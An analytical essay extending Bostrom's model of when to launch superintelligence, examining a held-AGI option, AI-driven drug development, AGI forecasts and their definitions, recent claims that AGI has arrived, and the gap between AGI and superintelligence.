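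Binder finds this gap worrying. A safety technique that cut the risk from 25% to 15% would bring it below the threshold for self-interested developers but leave it far above the threshold for humanity. Researchers who shared the technique could cause an earlier launch and make extinction more likely.

In this model, success is so valuable that nothing before it counts. Mathematically, the model is the same as the "unlimited" row of the first table, but with a much lower background risk. The size of the benefit therefore doesn't affect the date, and moving the threshold changes the date only by changing how dangerous the AI is. Doubling the initial risk still adds 6.6 years when safety work reduces that risk by 10% a year.

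But a machine has to be capable enough to count as a success. Binder assumes that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from every other threat. A machine at the level of the median adult presumably couldn't prevent a nuclear war, so launching it would add a new danger and leave most of the old ones in place. If the aim is to maximise humanity's expected survival time, and the machine reduces the yearly chance of extinction from other causes by only a tenth, the break-even risk is 10%, compared with 100% for a machine that ends those threats completely.

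## What if AI stopped short of superintelligence?

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Developers might instead build AGI, use it for medicine and other work, and postpone superintelligence. One commenter on the forum version of Bostrom's paper called the choice between superintelligence and nothing "a terribly false dichotomy", arguing that people could get very ambitious benefits from AI that is neither autonomous nor fully general. If postponing superintelligence is an option, the line between it and AGI matters because it determines how much of the benefit people can get before they take the further risk of launching superintelligence.

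### Adding the third option

Suppose developers have built and deployed an AGI and everyone has survived. Let $A$ be the life expectancy of people now alive if developers hold AI at that level for good, and let $S$ be their life expectancy after a successful launch of superintelligence. By the same arithmetic as for Bostrom's break-even risk, a launch with a further probability $x$ of killing everyone is better than stopping as long as

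$$x < 1 - \frac{A}{S}$$

The risk that people took to get AGI doesn't appear in the formula, because they have already survived it.

This rule compares launching at once with never launching, but developers who stop at AGI can still launch superintelligence later, when safety work has made it less dangerous. Bostrom's timing formula covers this case if the yearly death rate during the wait is set to $1/A$ instead of 2.5%. The table uses his 1,400 years for $S$, and its last two columns assume that the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year.

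| Life expectancy with held AGI | Highest further risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at which to launch if developers can wait | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years (no medical benefit) | 97% | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| 60 years | 96% | 6.7% | 4.9 years |
| 200 years | 86% | 1.9% | 10.6 years |
| 700 years | 50% | 0.3% | 18.6 years |
| 1,400 years | 0% | 0% | Never launch |

An AGI that raises life expectancy from 40 years to 200 has little effect on the now-or-never answer. Superintelligence would still be worth a risk of up to 86%, because it would raise life expectancy much further, to 1,400 years. But the best delay more than triples, and the risk at launch falls from about 10% to 2%. This is because the best date depends on people's annual risk of death while they wait, which the AGI has cut from 2.5% to 0.5%.

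Most of the value of such an AGI comes from making it safer to wait. If developers hold it forever, people get 200 years of life. If they hold it for 10.6 years and then launch superintelligence, people can expect about 1,313 years, compared with 1,169 if they had waited for superintelligence without the AGI. Those extra 144 years would justify a risk of up to 11% from the AGI itself. If superintelligence were impossible, the same AGI would justify a risk of up to 80%.

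In the bottom row, the AGI has already extended lifespan as far as superintelligence could, so no further risk is worth taking. But superintelligence might also make life better, and if it made life twice as good, a 50% risk would be acceptable again. It might also end threats that the AGI can't. Suppose the AGI cures ageing but leaves a 0.1% yearly chance that a war or pandemic kills everyone. Life expectancy under the AGI is then about 580 years instead of 1,400, and a superintelligence that removed those threats would be worth a risk of up to 58%.

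### Bostrom's results when death rates fall early

Bostrom considers a version of this option when he asks what would happen if death rates fell before the launch. The improvement could come from AI that falls short of AGI, from specialised uses of AGI that don't require full deployment, or from medical advances unrelated to AI. He thinks effective anti-ageing treatments especially could delay the best launch date considerably. They could do so even before they exist, because people who can confidently expect a treatment soon already have a longer life expectancy and so can wait longer for the launch.

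His example is a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years. People could then wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the same risk of dying as in ten years at present. If the death rate also falls by 90%, the wait consists of five years at 2.5% a year and 45 years at 0.25%, which together carry the same risk as nine and a half years at 2.5%. About 21% of people would die during the wait, instead of 71%. Under his undiscounted formula, a 50-year delay would be about right for an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year. Without the breakthrough, the best delay in that case is about nine years.

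The effect is smaller in his more detailed model, where safety work speeds up when AGI arrives and then slows down. He supposes that the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available, the same rate he expects with superintelligence. These are the best pauses when AGI is available from the start and progress slows the most.

| Initial risk | Death rate unchanged, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls, 3% discount rate | Death rate falls, 1.5% discount rate |
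|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 26.4 years | 43.0 years |

Bostrom says that lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% makes the pauses longer, "but not dramatically so". This holds for most of his cases, but not for the most dangerous ones. Of the 56 combinations of risk and schedule, 7 have a pause of more than ten years at 3%, and 13 at 1.5%. He gives no results for this schedule with a 1.5% rate and unchanged deaths, so part of the difference between the first and last columns may come from the discount rate.

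He offers two reasons why the effect is limited. First, most of the safety gains come early in the pause. In the schedule above, 1.3 years of work removes almost half of the initial risk, and the next five years remove only another 12% of the initial risk, so there is less to gain by waiting longer. Second, discounting makes people impatient even if they aren't dying. At a 3% rate, a year's delay reduces the value of a successful launch by about 5.5%, of which deaths account for 2.5 points. If almost nobody dies, the loss is still 3.1%. At a 1.5% rate, the loss falls from 4% to 1.6%, which is a proportionally larger drop.

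The results depend just as much on Bostrom's assumption that life will be twice as good after the launch. The death rate in these cases is the same before and after, so superintelligence adds no years of life, and the improvement in quality of life is the only reason left to launch it. If life were no better, launching would only add danger, and it would be best to pause forever. Bostrom acknowledges something close to this when he writes that launching could still be best even if people stopped dying altogether, provided that life afterwards is significantly better, people discount the future and AI keeps getting safer.

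An AGI held short of superintelligence would probably improve people's lives as well as lengthen them, by curing painful diseases or doing unpleasant work. Suppose it made life 1.5 times as good as it is now, and superintelligence would make life twice as good as it is now. If lifespans were equal, superintelligence would be worth a risk of at most 25%, rather than the 50% that would be worth taking if AGI made life no better. Bostrom's tables leave out this improvement, so they understate the case for delaying superintelligence when people are already using AGI.

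### How likely is life extension without superintelligence?

DaystarEld, a commenter on the forum version, objected that Bostrom asks what would follow from a fall in death rates but never how likely one is. The paper models eight schedules of safety progress in detail, but it gives no probability that biotechnology will greatly extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years without superintelligence. DaystarEld argued that the main tables in effect treat that chance as near zero. Another commenter correctly pointed out that Bostrom does discuss the possibility, but his discussion covers what would happen in that case, not how much weight it deserves.

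In what appears to be his reply to a related comment, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the timelines that are best for existing people. He noted that progress had been slow and that expensive treatments might not reach enough of the world. AI might speed up this work before superintelligence exists, which he took as another reason to put any pause as late as possible. He was less hopeful about cryonics, which means freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them later. He thought there was some chance that current methods already preserve people well enough, yet hardly anyone signs up.

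He gave no probability, but his formula shows where one would go. Suppose that each year there is a chance $b$ that medicine brings everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, without superintelligence. Counting lifespan alone, nobody would then have any reason to launch. While people are still waiting for that breakthrough, the immediate-launch threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r+b}$$

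so the chance of a breakthrough lowers the threshold in the same way as faster safety progress does.

Suppose medicine has a 2% chance of succeeding each year, or about one in three over 20 years. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by 20% a year, the best delay grows by only about four months, because developers will have made the launch fairly safe long before medicine is likely to succeed. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best policy changes from launching immediately to waiting about 12 years. If safety work achieves nothing, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 54%. DaystarEld's objection is therefore strongest against Bostrom's most alarming advice, to accept a very high risk when safety work is making little progress.

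### What AI has done for medicine so far

Drug development so far supports Bostrom's view that clinical trials will keep weaker AI from saving many lives quickly. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The candidate closest to approval, zasocitinib, was due for a decision in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

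China has moved faster. Canal 26's *La IA acelera la medicina* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the Chinese regulator had conditionally approved Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19. A chemical screening method reduced a library of about 49 billion compounds to just over 100, and AI took a few days to pick out nine, six of which proved highly active. The team then spent two years improving the chosen molecule, and three and a half years passed between finding the candidate and finishing the trials. That is quick for a new drug, but AI did its most impressive work in the first few days.

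Drug trials alone can take much longer. AIAIAI.FYI gives several months for the first phase, up to two years for the second and one to four years for the third. Only around 12% of drug candidates win approval, a rate that has hardly changed in decades, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*.

AI may be raising that rate. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from the second phase, compared with 29% across the industry. If success rates at the other stages stayed the same, that would raise the overall approval rate from 12% to about 19%. The data are limited, though, and these companies may be choosing easier diseases. Funding is also a poor guide to progress. BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports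 that Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug company, had raised at least $7.7 billion by November 2026 without testing a drug in people.

Some companies hope to avoid failed trials by simulating them first. KSL describes a start-up, BioinvestGPT, that gave Reuters its predictions for several trials before the results were known and got five of the first six right. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in nine. A simulation that predicts failures saves money and frees researchers to work on better drugs, but a promising drug still has to go through the real trial.

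Ageing is a harder target than an infection. A trial can show within weeks whether a COVID-19 drug works, but showing that a drug lengthens healthy people's lives could take decades. Researchers would like to use a substitute measure, such as an "ageing clock" that estimates biological age from proteins in the blood. NDTV Profit's *AI-Generated Drug Shows Early Signs Of Slowing Aging* reports on rentosertib, a drug that the biotech company Insilico Medicine designed with AI to treat a scarring disease of the lungs. Insilico reanalysed blood from a 12-week trial with 42 patients. Six clocks estimated that patients who took the drug were biologically 2.6 to 6.2 years younger than those on a placebo.

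This falls well short of showing that the drug extends life. The patients were ill, Insilico had designed the trial to study lungs, and the effect was largest around the fourth week, so it may not last. Scientists also disagree about whether the clocks measure ageing. But if regulators came to trust the clocks, trials of anti-ageing drugs could become much shorter, and a held AGI could start saving lives sooner.

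Stopping at AGI could still be worthwhile even if medical progress were slow. Suppose an AI held at that level took 30 years to develop a cure for ageing and get it to everyone. At Bostrom's death rate, just under half of the people now alive would live to receive it, and average life expectancy would be about 680 years. That is close to the 700-year row in the first table, where superintelligence is worth a risk of at most about 50%. If this took ten years instead of 30, the limit would be 21%.

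The limits would be even lower if superintelligence's cure also had to go through trials. If that cure took ten years to reach people and the AGI's took 30, going on to superintelligence would be worth a risk of at most 38%.

People's interests conflict in ways the average doesn't show. Someone with a life expectancy of ten years has about a one-in-seven chance of surviving another 20. If the AGI's cure takes 20 years, this person should accept a risk of up to 86% for a superintelligence that provides one immediately, while the average person should accept no more than 38%.

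Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Whether this counts as a benefit of AGI or of superintelligence depends on the definition. Bostrom cites the essay when he describes what superintelligence could do for medicine, and *Keep the Future Human* mentions Amodei's image of a country of geniuses when it describes the minimum for superintelligence. But a reader who sets a higher bar for superintelligence could call the same machines AGI. By that definition, people could get most of the medical benefit without building superintelligence, so much less further risk would be worth taking.

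### Do the dangers arrive first?

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects some dangerous abilities to arrive while AI is still weak in other areas. In September 2026 OpenAI designated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which fits that expectation. At the time, no AI-designed drug had full FDA approval, which requires clinical trials that a cyberattack doesn't need. However, a company's label for its own model doesn't show how many people the model could harm, and the ability to hack is far short of the ability to kill everyone.

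Keep the Future Human describes two uses of the same full AGI. A research hospital could use it to read every new medical paper, suggest diagnoses, plan treatments and manage trials, all at or above the level of the hospital's best specialists. A crime syndicate could use it to hack, impersonate and blackmail thousands of victims at once, while police forces automated much more slowly. The syndicate could start immediately, whereas the hospital would have to wait for its trials to finish.

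For this reason Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, they will more likely rise than fall. In the three-option calculation, $A$ could then be less than the 40 years people have now. In that case people would be worse off with AGI than without it, which would give them a reason to hurry on to superintelligence, just as a doubled death rate shortened the best pause in his earlier case. The commenter who complained of a false dichotomy shares part of this worry, and accepts that AI might spread destructive tools so widely that only a superintelligence could contain them.

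An AGI held short of superintelligence might make the first decade more dangerous and the following century much safer. A single life expectancy figure would not show this difference, and the best choice may depend on whether people can survive the dangerous early years. Defences such as better security software and faster vaccine production might help them do so, and AI could contribute to these defences. Bostrom allows that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, his approach would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

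### Can anyone hold AI at AGI?

So far the discussion has treated the hold as a matter of choice, but in practice a developer that stops at AGI has competitors that may continue. Bostrom suggests that two countries closely matched in AI, such as the United States and China, might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time. Inspectors could check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

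That check wouldn't work for a country that is using its AGI. Its data centres would have to keep running, and inspectors would have to tell whether they were being used to study cancer or to design the next AI system. An AGI good enough to replace medical researchers would presumably be good enough to replace AI researchers too, and might produce a superintelligence soon afterwards. Stopping at AGI therefore means forbidding one of the most profitable uses of an AGI while allowing almost every other use.

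Bostrom also lists ways a halt could backfire. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could make a sudden, more dangerous leap when the halt ended. In an extreme case, superintelligence might eventually run on hardware anyone could buy. Strict enforcement might need a state with alarming powers, and weak enforcement would favour the least cooperative countries. To show how a halt could become permanent, he compares leaders who keep postponing a launch to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait another minute. He thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay unless one developer or an international body were in full control.

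Another forum commenter replied that most of these objections only describe a failed halt, since a successful one would also stop work on chips and algorithms. The commenter added that governments already control nuclear material and biological weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no harder to control for now. The comparison is reasonable for a ban on building bigger systems, but weaker for a halt that leaves AGI in use, because thousands of companies would need daily access to AGI and they don't need it to plutonium. Nobody can know in advance that a halt will succeed, so a decision analysis has to include the chance that it fails.

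The timing formula can include it. Let $m_A$ be the death rate under the held AGI, $h$ the yearly chance that the hold breaks down, and $p_R$ the risk when a reckless rival then launches superintelligence. Careful developers should launch when their own risk has fallen to

$$p^* = \frac{m_A - m_1 + h\,p_R}{m_A + r + h}$$

In the case where AGI gives people 200 years and the risk from superintelligence starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year, the best delay is 10.6 years if the hold is certain to last. If the hold has a 5% chance of breaking down each year and a rival's launch would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, the best delay falls to 2.9 years. Developers should then launch at a risk of about 11% instead of 2%. A small yearly chance of failure cancels the extra waiting time that better medicine had justified. If the rival's launch had a 20% chance of killing everyone, the best delay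 would be about six years.

These figures are based on a fixed chance of a breakdown, but governments could lower it. In this example, cutting it from 5% to 1% a year would lengthen the best delay from 2.9 years to about seven. Better verification is therefore very valuable to people who want to wait, even if it remains imperfect.

### Where to stop

Some proposals would stop AI development before AGI, which avoids the difficulty of holding it there. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a long delay in which genetically engineered geniuses would help people prepare. Such a ban would be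 easier to check than a hold on a working AGI, but people would go without the AGI's medical help while they waited.

Keep the Future Human also proposes stopping before full AGI, but would keep using "Tool AI", its term for narrow systems and general-purpose AI at about the level of an average person, all under guaranteed human control. Its examples include advanced coding assistants and research tools. Mprosevir and rentosertib offer some support for this approach, since their developers used specialised AI methods. But neither drug has yet shown that such tools can greatly increase life expectancy. If Tool AI gave people 60 years instead of 40, and the choice were now or never, Bostrom's arithmetic would still favour superintelligence at any risk below 96%. The case for stopping at Tool AI depends on waiting for a safer launch, on giving weight to future generations, or on rejecting his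 arithmetic altogether.

"Stop at AGI" could therefore describe opposite policies. If AGI means a machine at the level of the median adult, as it does for Genewein and colleagues, stopping there leads to something close to Tool AI, provided people can control the machine. If AGI means a machine that matches the top experts at everything and needs no supervision, stopping there still means building what *Keep the Future Human* argues against building.

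## How far do the dates of AGI and superintelligence depend on their definitions?

A reader using Bostrom's timing results has to estimate how long the wait for AGI will be, and forecasts differ by decades depending on what the forecasters mean by AGI. In September 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known executives said AGI was already here.

### Forecasts and their wording

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, asks about an easier and a harder version of AGI. An early version of the easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single system to pass four tests. It had to be mistaken for a person in a typed conversation, score 90% on a test of common-sense language understanding, match a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the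 old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. Metaculus now calls such a system "weakly general AI".

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria for the harder question. The system must survive a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it, and assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exams without falling below 75% on any, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

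In 2026 the median forecast was September 2027 for the easier threshold and November 2030 for the harder one. These medians are unstable, and a copy of the list from July 2026 gives August 2028 and October 2032. The harder threshold adds about three years in the first set of forecasts and about four in the second.

Some of the criteria have little to do with how useful a system would be. The early version of the easier question requires the training data to contain fewer than ten past SAT exams, so a model trained on most of the web might fail because its data contained too many. Neither question mentions medicine, which provides most of the benefit in Bostrom's model.

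The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert on its panel expects this in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. But both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 50% chance only after that.

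Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI is 2038. He means AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the speed of scientific and technological progress.

The oldest forecasts here come from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). The median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, was 2047. The median date for "full automation of labour", which applies the same test to every occupation, was 2116.

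The next table puts these dates into the first stage of Bostrom's model, the wait for AGI. It assumes that a launch in 2026 would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, that safety work reduces this risk by 5% a year, and that 2.5% of people die each year.

| Threshold | Main requirement | Median date | Risk on arrival | People now alive who die first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Four tests, including a video game | 2027 | 48% | 2% |
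| First general AI system | Four harder tests, including a model car | 2030 | 41% | 10% |
| Transformative AI (Ord) | Could take over the world; science at twice the speed | 2038 | 27% | 26% |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | 2047 | 17% | 41% |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beats 90% of professionals in each non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 15% | 45% |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | 2116 | 0.5% | 89% |

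The starting risk is the same in every row to isolate the effect of the date, although a machine that could take over the world is presumably more dangerous than one that can play a video game.

The date affects the length of the recommended pause much less than it affects these two columns. In Bostrom's slowest schedule, with a 3% discount rate, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk on arrival is 20% or 50%, and 3.6 months if it is 5%. So over most of the table, the length of the pause changes by at most a year, while the year it should begin changes by more than two decades.

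Metaculus also asks about the world five years after AGI, and the median forecast is that infectious diseases will then kill 71 people per 100,000 each year. This is almost exactly the death rate from all causes that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch. Only 14 people made this forecast, but they evidently weren't imagining a machine that would end most deaths as soon as it arrived. Anyone who took the date from Metaculus and the 1,400 years from Bostrom would probably be combining figures for two different machines.

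### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Forecasts can differ because people mean different things by AGI or because they disagree about the future of AI. We can partly separate these causes by comparing forecasts in which only the wording changes.

The 2023 survey comes close to this. Its two dates were 69 years apart, even though a machine that can do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full automation takes longer because businesses must also adopt the technology. But both survey questions told researchers to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the wording, perhaps because people think of harder cases when they picture whole jobs, and this is a reason to distrust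 both dates.

The survey's definitions are also easy to confuse. Sarma and colleagues at the research institute RAND first describe high-level machine intelligence as outperforming humans at every task. Later they describe it as doing most professions as well as a typical person, which is the definition from an earlier survey that Bostrom co-wrote. The second definition is much easier to meet, yet they give the same date, 2047, for both. Language models drafted most of their text, and the researchers checked it.

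On Metaculus, the choice of definition affects the forecast date less than uncertainty about AI does. The medians for the two thresholds are about three years apart, but the middle half of the forecast for the harder one runs from March 2028 to October 2036. A small market on Manifold with the same criteria gave an expected date of 2036. The gap between that date and Metaculus's median is nearly twice as large as the gap between the two Metaculus medians, although the Manifold date is an average, which a few very late guesses can pull up.

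Forecasters also disagree about clearly defined events. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute that asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Within a year, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list, though mathematicians still have to check it. If it is correct, the event happened 14 years before the deadline, and no definition of AGI would have made the low forecasts more accurate.

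Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some, but not all, of the disagreement. They note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasts have moved earlier under every definition they consider. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence became 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation 48 years earlier.

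They also separate three events that people call the arrival of AGI: the first system with the ability exists, companies use it widely, and its effects on society become measurable. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In a model like Bostrom's, the danger could begin with the first event and most of the benefit could come only with the third.

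RAND ran exercises in 2024 in which participants discussed how a government should respond to AGI. Their recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

### Has AGI already arrived?

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there", according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such declaration of the year. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors, with 400,000 more to come.

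The AGI Society found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It acknowledged that researchers have no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The organisation behind the test nevertheless warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on research-level mathematics, but 72.6% on a computer-use test and 57.9% on a command-line test. Nobody has tested it directly on some of the other proposed measures. The proposed Navier–Stokes solution doesn't count towards Astra's record, because a stronger internal model produced the proof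 and Astra only helped to check it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected that such a large claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. For his own definition, he and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and proposed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence that a system has general ability.

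Others think that AGI arrived long before Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who argues that even the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. He and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that AGI already existed, because models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas adds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence.

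Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. He thinks it still lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that AI needs so much text to learn. In his view, a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less.

Brockman's statement wouldn't settle either of the Metaculus questions. Either can resolve on a confident and credible statement from a system's developers that it meets the listed criteria, but "We're there" could refer to any criteria.

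Applying Bostrom's timetable literally gives odd results, because the dates of the pause depend on the definition of AGI. If the best pause is 1.3 years, then on Brockman's view of AGI it began in September 2026 and should end with a launch around the start of 2028. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, it ended no later than the spring of 2025, when developers should have launched a system that could not provide a cure for any disease. By the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, the pause probably won't begin for more than two decades.

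The value of the pause depends on whether researchers now have a system they can study to make safety work much faster. If the risk kept falling by 5% a year, instead of the 70% that Bostrom assumes at first, a pause of 1.3 years would remove only about 6% of it. Neither Brockman's claim nor Huang's is evidence about which rate applies to Astra.

### How long from AGI to superintelligence?

The Metaculus user casens asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) how much time would separate weakly general AI from superintelligence. The median answer was 42 months in late 2024, 33 by October 2025 and 28 in 2026. The middle half of the 2026 forecast ran from about 8 months to almost ten years.

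These forecasts are hard to reconcile. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027 and superintelligence follows 28 months later, superintelligence will arrive in January 2030. That is ten months before Metaculus's median date for the "first general AI system", which has to do much less than a superintelligence. Different people answered the questions, and medians can't strictly be added. The requirement to assemble a model Ferrari may also explain part of the mismatch, since AI could become superhuman at thinking before robots can put small parts together. But an analyst who used both forecasts could end up planning for superintelligence to arrive before AGI.

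The 28-month gap also applies to only one definition of AGI. If AGI arrived in 2023, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed, adding 28 months would put superintelligence in the spring of 2026 at the latest. The higher the bar for AGI, the shorter the gap to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a milestone at which AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. A system at that level is much closer to superintelligence than one that matches a median adult.

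Genewein and colleagues place AGI at the level of the median adult and superintelligence beyond large groups of experts, so the gap between their definitions is one of the widest. They describe four ways to get from one to the other. Developers could enlarge existing systems, discover a better kind of AI, or combine many AIs into a collective more capable than its members. AI could also speed up AI research, and so improve itself faster. Several of these could happen at once.

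For the first route, Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly the industry's "effective compute" is growing. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms do about three times as much with the same hardware. Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10. At that rate, a company that could only just run one AGI could run 10,000 four years later.

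Ten thousand median adults are not equivalent to ten thousand experts, however, and no one knows how much the extra computing would increase ability. If computing grows tenfold a year, AI climbs one step a year if each step up in ability needs ten times the computing of the last, but its ability grows tenfold a year if ability is proportional to computing. AI that improves AI research could make growth faster still, and growth could keep accelerating until some bottleneck slows it. Genewein and colleagues think the transformation could take months or decades, and they don't claim to know which.

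Tom Davidson modelled the last of these routes for Open Philanthropy in 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, his results suggest that AI might go from slightly speeding up research to fully replacing human researchers in only a few years, because even partial automation speeds up the next step. That period ends at about the point where AI would first count as AGI under many definitions, so it is a different interval from the one on Metaculus. The result depends mainly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks, which is hard to estimate, and nobody has systematically replicated the model.

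Ord doubts that AI research by AI will set off an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He also says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months, a possibility he associates with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In a more unusual argument, he asked Wiblin to imagine a superintelligence emerging from a data centre with extraordinary talent but no experience, like the brightest graduate a university has ever produced. Apple would not make that graduate its chief executive. Some knowledge comes only from working with particular people and living through events that haven't happened yet, and running a million copies of the superintelligence wouldn't make those events happen sooner.

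He estimates that the system would need between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Copies of the system could shorten this time by pooling their experience. If he is right, "superintelligence" has at least two dates, one for the intelligence and a later one for the competence.

Such a delay, like slow clinical trials, would reduce the value of a launch without necessarily reducing its risk. Genewein and colleagues also caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing at all.

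### When the gap matters for timing

Suppose that AGI has just arrived, that a superintelligence would have a 20% chance of killing everyone if developers could launch it today, and that safety work reduces that risk by 20% a year. The next table shows what happens before superintelligence becomes available. Its last three rows use the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the Metaculus forecast.

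| Gap between AGI and superintelligence | People who die during the gap | Risk when superintelligence becomes available | Further pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.2% | 19.7% | 3.1 years |
| 8 months | 1.7% | 17% | 2.5 years |
| 28 months | 5.7% | 12% | 10 months |
| 9.8 years | 22% | 2.3% | None |

If superintelligence follows AGI by four weeks, it makes almost no difference which of the two a timing model means by "AGI". Few people die in those four weeks, the risk barely changes, and the AGI doesn't have time to get a new drug through trials. Developers who start their 3.2-year wait on the wrong date will launch a month late, which is far less than the uncertainty in any of the other figures.

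If the gap is nearly ten years, however, safety work would have brought the risk well below the level at which waiting stops being worthwhile, so developers should launch superintelligence as soon as they have it. If they started the 3.2-year wait only then, people would lose about 68 of the 1,081 years of life they could otherwise expect.

More importantly, there would be two decisions to make. New drugs could get through trials during those years, which would make it safer to wait for superintelligence, and people would have seen how the AGI behaved. They might reasonably launch the first system but not the second. A model with a single launch can't represent that choice.

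How much a long gap helps depends on the rate of safety progress. On the October 2025 page for casens's question, Metaculus forecasters put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if it arrives between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. Between the midpoints of those periods, the risk falls by about 4% a year. At this slower rate, a gap of 28 months would reduce a 20% risk only to 18%, and 5.7% of people would die during the gap. By Bostrom's undiscounted formula, existing people would do better without the gap. The comparison is rough, because AI that takes longer to build may be a different kind of AI.

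The length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence depends partly on developers, who can lengthen it by stopping at AGI. But if AGI would lead to superintelligence within four weeks unless somebody intervened, companies would have little time to investigate the system and governments would have little time to negotiate a halt. They would have to decide whether to go on to superintelligence before anyone switched on the AGI.

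## What happens when a rule has to name the threshold?

"Pause once AGI exists" could be good advice under every admissible definition of AGI and still fail as a rule. Someone taking advice can judge for herself when it applies, but a rule has to specify when to act for several people, who may disagree or have money at stake.

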